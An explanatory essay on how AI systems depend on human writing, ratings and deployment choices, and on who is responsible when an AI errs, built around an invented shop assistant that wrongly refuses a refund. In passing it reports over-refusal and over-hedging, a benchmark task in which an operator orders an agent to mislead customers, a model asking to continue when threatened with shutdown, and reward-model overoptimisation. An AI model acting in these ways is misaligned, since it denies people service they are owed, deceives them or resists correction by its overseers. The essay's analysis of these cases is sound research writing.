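# How far AI capability depends on human feedback, labour and deployment, and where agency and responsibility lie

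## What is being asked, and how a current AI system is made

Current AI systems, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service software, depend on human work at almost every stage of their making and use. People wrote the text from which the systems learn. Other people correct and rate their answers, design tests for them, build the software around them and decide where to use them. Some scholars hold that an AI system's abilities are largely the abilities of these people in another form. Others think that some systems have become actors, with effects that nobody can trace to one person.

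Part of the disagreement is over two empirical questions: how much a given human contribution adds to what a system can do, and whether a machine could supply it instead. The rest is about responsibility for harm and about agency, the capacity to act rather than merely to behave. Accounts of agency differ. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sorts forms of agency by whether they are moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human.

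An invented but ordinary example helps keep these matters apart. A customer asks an online shop's AI assistant to refund a pair of boots bought 38 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 45 days, but the assistant politely and wrongly replies that the return window closed after 30 days, and refuses. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI systems, includes a similar task in which a customer has five items to return or exchange. The system has to notice that the store's return window is 45 days, not 30, which makes one of the items refundable.

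### From training text to a refused refund

The core of the assistant is a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer, the organisation that makes the model, does not write rules about refunds into it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the steps of development as sourcing data, pretraining, post-training and integration into a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

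In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights after its errors to make the right continuation more likely. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, patterns of argument and many shop policies. The people who wrote this text are by far the largest group whose work enters the assistant, and most of them never gave explicit consent. Engineers design the network and collect the text. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) adds the people who clean it, including content moderators, because automatic filters often miss the subtler kinds of harmful material. If most return policies in the cleaned text give customers 30 days, the model will probably learn to expect 30.

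A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to behave in a role such as shop assistant. Companies pay data workers to write, label, rate or check material for AI. In post-training, these workers write ideal answers to difficult requests and rank several of the model's own answers by preference. A reward model learns from those rankings and can then score new answers far faster than people could. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests, and rubrics, which are written marking guides that list what a good answer must contain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from larger models and more data.

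Some post-training is specific to customer support and involves the company's own employees. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent whose training draws on human operators' past replies. It adds a compliance judge, which compares the model's answers with a rulebook compiled from instructions already in the model's prompt. The judge is needed because a true answer can still break the rules. For example, the agent might look up the bonus due to a customer who invited a friend, and then quote it to the friend. The judge does not favour a refusal over a substantive answer that follows the rules. This matters in the boots example because a scoring scheme that treated refusal as the safe option could well teach an assistant to refuse too often.

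The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. Its staff, or a firm it hires, write standing instructions that go into the prompt (the text the model receives) along with the customer's message. They also build or buy the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold lets the assistant look up orders, open the policy page and issue refunds. A model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal is called an AI agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a stateless model, which turns a prompt into a response, with an agent, which runs such a model in a persistent loop of perception, reasoning and action. Calling a system an agent does not settle whether it has agency. *Agents Without Agency*, a paper with roots in anthropology and sociology, warns that convincing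 the public that models are "agentic" can move blame away from the companies that make them.

On the day of the refusal, the scaffold places the customer's message in the prompt. The model writes a request to look up the order, and the scaffold runs the search and returns the purchase date. The model should then ask for the policy page. Instead, it uses the familiar 30 days and writes the refusal, which goes out without any employee reading it.

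The error could equally have started elsewhere. A manager may have extended the window to 45 days and left the old figure in the prompt. Raters may have preferred brief, firm answers to ones where the model checked first. Sometimes the instructions themselves are at fault. In one task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator orders a support agent never to tell customers about a denied refund, and to say that the request is with the finance department, although nobody sent it there. The benchmark marks the agent wrong if it obeys.

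### Capability and performance in use

The model would very likely apply a 45-day rule correctly if the policy page were pasted into the prompt, so the refusal does not show that it lacks the ability. Capability means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone has found for it, as opposed to what it does in ordinary use, with a hurried customer and an old prompt. Researchers use the word elicitation for getting a finished model to show an ability it already has, through prompts, tools or light training. Because someone may always find a better prompt, a test score is only a lower bound on capability, provided the model had not seen the answers beforehand.

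*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on two benchmarks and scores reliability separately from accuracy. To calculate outcome consistency, one of twelve measures, the researchers run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An assistant that grants the boots refund in five of ten identical runs scores 0, one that grants it in nine scores 0.64, and one that grants it every time scores 1. An assistant that wrongly refuses every time also scores 1, so the measure only makes sense alongside an accuracy figure. Another measure tracks whether rewording a request matters, for instance when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Across 24 months of model releases, the researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The *International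 AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

### Three kinds of dependence and a test for them

The claim that the assistant "depends on people" can mean different things. One test that helps tell them apart is to remove the human contribution and see what the system can still do.

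Dependence in training means that the developer needed the contribution once, to make the system. The test is to make the system again without that contribution, such as the data workers' rankings, and compare the two versions. Hardly anyone can afford to do this in full for a leading model, so the evidence tends to come from smaller models or from removing one ingredient at a time.

Dependence in use means that the system needs the contribution each time it does the task. One can test this by leaving the finished system unchanged, withdrawing human help and counting how many requests it still handles correctly. During the test, nobody answers the assistant's questions, approves its refunds or repairs its mistakes. The test can overstate dependence, because a company may require a human step that the system could manage without. In the default mode of *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 120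 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, the agent only prepares a draft, and the software submits it after the customer has confirmed the required details. Nothing can be submitted without the customer, even if the agent could complete the task alone.

AI systems also depend on people for goals and standards, because people decide what is worth doing and what counts as doing it well. One can test for this dependence by withholding the goal or the marking standard and checking whether the system can still pick worthwhile tasks and tell success from failure. Without the shop's return policy, the assistant can still write a fluent decision about the boots, but there is no standard that makes 30 days wrong and 45 days right. *CXBench* illustrates how the same runs can look fairly competent or quite poor, depending on which requirements people chose to write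 down. Across 840 runs by seven models, about 69% reached the right outcome, but only about 14% also followed the required process, which can include explaining the customer's rights or obtaining authorisation before an action.

A contribution needed to make an AI model may not be needed to keep it running. The clearest example is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall such a model after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and others can run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Suppose the shop keeps a copy on its own computers. The copy would answer customers as before even if the people whose writing went into the model stopped writing, the raters found other jobs and the developer went out of business. Without those same people before training, there would have been no such model to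 download. The model does still need current information from the shop. When staff change the return window, the weights stay the same, so somebody, or software that somebody set up, has to supply the new number.

### Three views of the assistant, and who answers for the refusal

*Behind the Paper*, an author's note on an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, describes a debate that swings between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an autonomous actor. It proposes another view, in which action is spread across people, AI systems and institutions. Each position has defenders, and each leads to a different reply when the customer complains.

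Rani and Williams, who work at the UN's labour agency, the International Labour Organization, but write in their own name, regard the autonomy of AI as a myth. They use the term "heteromation" for automated systems that rely on vast and often invisible human labour, and they call human input "the lifeline of the AI ecosystem". Bennett, Catanzariti and Tollon (2025), in *Everybody knows what a pothole is*, reach a similar position from workshops with AI practitioners about collecting, cleaning and labelling data. They argue that networks of human and machine labour are themselves a form of intelligence underlying AI, and that the usual description of this work as a "pipeline" hides the judgement it takes. Sarkar (2023) made the case earlier and more bluntly in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, arguing that crediting machines with agency takes it away from the people whose agency the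 machines replay.

If they are right, people used a machine to refuse, and people must answer for the refusal. Sarkar prefers to call AI a tool, which directs the complaint to its maker and its user, here the developer and the shop. Sarkar wants to credit a third party, the data labellers, but it would be strange to blame them too, given how little they earn and how little say they have. Bennett and colleagues would probably resist a search for one party at fault, since they want to look beyond a linear model of responsibility.

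*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that certain advanced AI systems now form a fourth societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. It describes this as a functional claim and does not attribute personhood or consciousness to AI. By its criterion, something is an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. A refund assistant whose decisions customers cannot appeal to a human nearly meets this criterion, but its authority comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it.

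In 2024 Air Canada argued, as a tribunal read its defence, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a passenger travelling to his grandmother's funeral that he could claim a bereavement refund after booking, and the airline then refused to pay, as the legal news site QLS Proctor recounts. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission", according to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not make the airline's argument. They say that calling AI an actor does not settle who is accountable, and they leave open both liability for the deployer and a no-fault compensation scheme for victims. The customer could get the money back under either, but only liability would require the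 shop to answer for the assistant.

Those who spread ability and responsibility more widely point out that nobody in the story refused the refund alone. On ability, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) treats intelligence as social and describes "composite actors that are neither purely human nor purely machine". On responsibility, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that no one in the chain from developer through deployers to users has a complete picture of how the system works. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. The danger for the customer is that the developer may then blame the shop's prompt while the shop blames the developer's model.

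*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) illustrates the idea with a child who compulsively washes his hands and wears a wristband that warns him when his stress rises. The child, the device and the therapists produce the behaviour together, and Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility cannot be assigned to any of them separately. For the boots, that would mean examining the whole arrangement, including who could have noticed the error and whether the customer had anywhere to appeal, before asking what each party owes. Ordinary blame has further conditions, such as knowledge and control, which the people involved may only partly meet. Kropp and Renner do keep one asymmetry, which is that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI, and the AI is not one of them. In the shop, those actors are the managers who gave the assistant the power to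 refuse.

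## What AI systems take from text that people have written

The refund assistant learned from reviews, manuals, forum answers and return policies that people wrote for other people to read. What a model learns from this writing depends on how its predictions are scored during pretraining.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text in tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. At each point in a document, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes the loss as −log₂ *p*, which measures it in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and 1/1,000 gives about 10.

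The pretraining loss is the average penalty over a long text. It also measures compression, because a model with a loss of 2 bits per token can compress the text to about 2 bits per token. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, as if the model were guessing at random among four tokens. The penalty has no upper limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was otherwise.

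Suppose half of all return policies give customers 30 days and one in eight gives them 45. A model that predicts the number from these frequencies alone has a loss of 1 bit when it is 30 and 3 bits when it is 45. To do better, the model has to use information from earlier in the document, such as the name of the shop.

The same pressure applies to facts, styles and methods. To predict what follows "the capital of Australia is", a model needs a fact. Halfway through an angry review, it needs the reviewer's tone. After "4,817 × 3,926 =", it needs a method, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and people have written out the products of very few. A model that has only memorised some products will fail on the rest, while one whose weights carry out something like multiplication will do better on all of them. The pressure is weak, though, for anything that rarely comes up in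 the text. It also favours what people wrote over what is true, so a model can lower its loss by repeating a mistake that most writers make.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares about 30 public models and finds that their average benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well they compress text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, goes further, arguing that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

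### Large models as a cultural technology

If AI systems get their intelligence from predicting human writing, perhaps that intelligence belongs to the writers. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues compare large models to writing and print, which let people use what others have learned, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that knowledge. They argue that it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents in the making. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model condenses a vast body of writing in a similar way, and can produce a typical return policy that no shop ever wrote. Farrell and colleagues therefore want people to ask the same questions about large models that they asked about earlier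 technologies of this kind, including how the gains are split between those who produce information and those who distribute it.

This is a good description of pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what people wrote. The strongest objection concerns the training that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model itself, rather than an outside writer, produces many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that nobody had written down, which a library or a market price cannot do.

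Farrell and colleagues could reply that o3 started from the same human writing as GPT-4o, and that people still chose the problems and the checks. That is a fair point about where the abilities came from, but it doesn't limit what they can lead to. Mathematicians also learn from textbooks, and nobody calls them a cultural technology for it, so learning from other people's writing doesn't by itself settle whether something is a tool or an agent.

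### Tracing an ability to particular writers

Sarkar complains that machines replay the agency of uncredited people, but identifying those people is a practical problem. It is easiest when a model copies their words. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, from 2022, Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of a training passage and checked whether they continued it word for word. By this test, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models were much more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in the data. OLMoTrace, a tool that Liu and colleagues released in 2025, takes seconds to search trillions of tokens of a model's training text for exact matches with its answer. A match proves that the words were in the training text, but the model might have written the same answer without that document.

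Influence functions address this second problem by estimating how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Roughly, the method compares the way the document shifts the weights with the shift that would make the answer more likely. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, and that a typical answer did not come from a handful of memorised passages. In one test, a model replied to the threat of being shut down by asking to continue. The passages that most influenced this reply mostly shared words with it in a small model, but shared its theme in the largest.

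In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. The models drew on different documents for each factual question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical questions, the same documents tended to help with every problem of a given type. These documents seldom contained the answer, but many demonstrated the method in a worked formula or in code.

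These are estimates, and Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training text. Testing them directly would mean retraining the model without each document, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Still, the results suggest that one can sometimes trace a fact to particular pages, while a method comes from thousands of writers, any one of whom could be left out with little effect. The "30 days" in the boots refusal probably also comes from many writers. Deleting any one shop's policy from the training text would change nothing, but deleting all the 30-day policies probably would. This makes it hard to pay each writer for their contribution, even though the model depends on their combined work.

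### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate the supply of web text from the size of Google's index. About 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text each and 4 bytes to a token, come to some 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they reach a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on once duplicates are removed, but that training on it several times can have the effect of up to five times as much text. This leaves an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. At the time of the revision, the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow fortyfold and use up the stock in a little over four years, so the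 median estimate for when that happens is 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

The forecast assumes that developers keep scaling up as before, until a single training run takes about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. That has not happened so far. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a five-hundredth of the forecast's figure. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities.

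Human text is not plentiful. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and a standard rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens. But developers often train a smaller model on much more text, because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models are trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per weight as the rule suggests. At that extreme, the same computation would process about 180 trillion tokens, which would take nearly half the effective stock unless the developer repeated text or generated more.

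Some algorithmic progress may consist of making better use of human text. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer text cut the computation needed to reach a given test performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet. People still wrote the text, but a trained classifier, rather than voters, selected what was most likely to improve a model. The experiment used ten million times less computation than 10²⁶ operations, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text.

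### Training on machine-written text

Developers can also have models write new training text (synthetic text), but this could make rare things disappear. Suppose one return policy in 1,000 allows returns for 100 days, and a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new policies. The chance that none of them allows 100 days is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a new model trained only on those policies has no example of the 100-day rule to learn from, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

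Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace them, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

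In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, published the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that older internet data remain available when a new model appears. In their experiments, performance worsened when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to them. They proved a version of this for linear regression, a simple way of fitting a line to data. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the error is *n* times the original. With accumulation, the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the data and adds 1/*n*² as much error. The total stays below 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is π²/6, or about 1.64 times the original error.

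Developers want each new model to improve on the last, not just avoid collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically in *Strong Model Collapse* (also 2024) that even a small fixed share of inferior synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Experimental results are more encouraging. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). With large training sets, models trained on one-third machine-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training only on ordinary ones.

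So synthetic text can help a model learn more from the same amount of human text, at least in models of the size Kang and colleagues used. Training still depends on human text, because people wrote the original pages that were rephrased, and the model that rephrased them had learned from text people wrote.

### The pretraining figures of 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham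 (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirming the title. They do count against the idea that pretraining has already stalled for lack of text, but it is uncertain how much more they show. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so the curve may be weak evidence about prose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the sudden drop: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once.

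Mowshowitz notes that text-prediction loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a constant perplexity rises about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models as it does at the frontier, with a range from 35% to 75%. Large gains are evidently possible without better prediction of text, although they may require other human contributions, such as ratings and tests.

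None of this measures how much a leading model still depends on human text. A loss curve would look the same whether the improvement came from new human writing, synthetic text, a better algorithm or more computation. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the share of human text while holding the rest fixed, as Kang and colleagues did with small models. Only a developer with the necessary data and computing power could run that experiment on a leading model.

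## How human ratings change what a model does

A pretrained model given a complaint about a pair of boots may continue with another complaint, since review sites are full of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one way to use people's example answers and rankings to train the model to respond as a shop assistant would.

### Example answers, comparisons and a reward model

The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion weights, and hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia.

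The contractors first wrote example answers. GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 prompts with such answers, learning to predict them token by token, as it had learned to predict web pages. For each prompt in another set of about 33,000, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's own answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

A reward model then learned to give each answer a score that would predict these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

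P(rater prefers 1 to 2) = sigmoid(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the model opens the policy page before deciding in one reply to the boots customer and refuses at once in another, the reward model might score the replies 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would choose the first reply. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction. The penalty for a poor prediction is the same logarithmic one as in pretraining, applied to the rater's choice instead of the next token.

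No reward model could predict these choices perfectly, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In one experiment, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied their training data and 70% of those made by other contractors. The scores therefore reflected more than the tastes of the people who supplied the data.

In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers. The reward model scored these answers, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A fairly small number of human judgements can therefore steer a much larger amount of training.

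The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the researchers added a carefully chosen set of examples to GPT-3's prompt, so a good prompt would have achieved part of the improvement without any training. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The smaller model is unlikely to have contained more knowledge, but it was better at doing what people asked. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

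The researchers' instructions also affected the model through the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward humility, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged even on easy questions. The model said there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted the model to the preferences of their contractors, their customers and themselves, which is a much narrower target than "human values".

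### What optimisation does to an answer's probability

If training pursued the reward alone, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

For a given prompt, let *p*₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *p*(*y*) the new model's. The divergence is the average of ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

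Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem, which takes only a few lines to derive. Define a candidate model *p*\* by

*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(*p*\*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*. Put this into the objective, and the terms containing *p*₀ cancel, leaving

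β ln *Z* − β × (divergence of *p* from *p*\*)

The first term does not depend on the new model. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best choice is *p* = *p*\*, which makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β).

Suppose the starting model opens the policy page in 1% of its replies, these replies score 2 points more than the alternatives, and β is 0.5. Their weight grows by a factor of exp(2/0.5) = exp(4), or about 54.6, so their new share is 0.546 / (0.546 + 0.99), or about 36%. Raising the share to 100% would bring the full 2 points of reward, but the divergence would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty would then be 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 points, which would make the net score lower than if the model had not changed at all. With β at 0.25, the share would be 97%. But if the starting model never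 opened the policy page, the share would remain zero at any β, because zero times any factor is zero.

Rafailov and colleagues use the same equation to train a language model without a separate reward model. Their method writes an answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The unknown *Z* cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so the language model can learn directly from the comparisons. In their tests, on models with up to 6 billion weights, this worked at least as well as the longer procedure.

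### Whether ratings create abilities

The example shows why many researchers think ratings bring out abilities without creating them. The optimisation multiplies the probability of answers the model could already give, so it cannot produce answers the model was unable to give before.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how far a model could get without ratings. They took a pretrained model with 65 billion weights and trained it on just 1,000 prompts with good answers, using no comparisons and no reward model. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answer as equal or better in 65% of cases against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and in 43% against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining,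 and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

That is a lot to get from 1,000 examples, though ties count in LIMA's favour and GPT-4 still won 57% of the comparisons outright. A preference between two chat answers is also weak evidence about hard tasks. LIMA still relied on some human ratings, because 400 of its examples came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the researchers chose top answers with a score of at least 10 from readers' votes. *LIMA* shows that a few well-chosen answers can replace many human comparisons of answers, at least for style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis is hard to test because its supporters have never precisely defined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

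The mathematics is also idealised. A real language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so "zero" in practice means that an answer never comes up during training. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts, and the algorithm can only reward answers that appear. But a developer can repeat the process, starting each round from the model just trained. With the numbers above, each round multiplies the odds of an answer by 54.6, so an answer that began with a probability of one in 10,000 would reach about 94% after three rounds. Whether to call this "bringing out" an ability is partly a matter of taste.

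The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas real training adjusts weights that the model uses for all prompts, so training on some can improve or worsen its responses to others. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and to answer questions about code, although over 96% of its training prompts were in English and few concerned code. It also got worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing pretraining text back in only partly reversed this decline. The penalty also has to be set carefully, since *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that how far a model can usefully diverge varies with its size.

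### Models that judge by written principles

If ratings mostly select among answers a model can already give, perhaps a model could select them instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried this at Anthropic for judgements about harm in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote 16 principles, one of which is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

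In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrote it to advise against the idea. A pretrained model then learned from the revised answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and picked the better one according to a principle, and a reward model learned from these choices. The rest of the process was ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

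Models made all 182,831 comparisons about harm, while people made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human judgements of harm. The resulting assistant almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that".

This does not quite prove that the model was the better judge. The human judgements of harm came from an earlier project, whose instructions had probably led workers to favour evasive answers. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowd workers to prefer answers in which the assistant explained its objections. So part of the new assistant's advantage may come from clearer instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

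People still supplied the principles, the comparisons about helpfulness, 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and the worked examples that showed the model how to judge. Bai and colleagues say that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

Anthropic has since handed more of the work to its models. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company explains that its model Claude uses the current principles to write training conversations and rank possible answers, which can help train later versions. The principles are now a long document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with contributions from many people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models.

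The 2023 version of Claude's constitution borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to the trade-press report *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following*. Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the new version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping to make bioweapons. Anthropic's models apply these standards and have helped draft them, but the company decides what they are. Other laboratories may divide the work differently.

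### Optimising the reward model too far

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and strong optimisation against it tends to find answers it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked its scores from both reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score exceeded it by a growing margin.

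They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-*n*, leaves the language model alone, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With *d* as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the gain falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b* and peaks at half that distance. In the second, the gain peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which it falls to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

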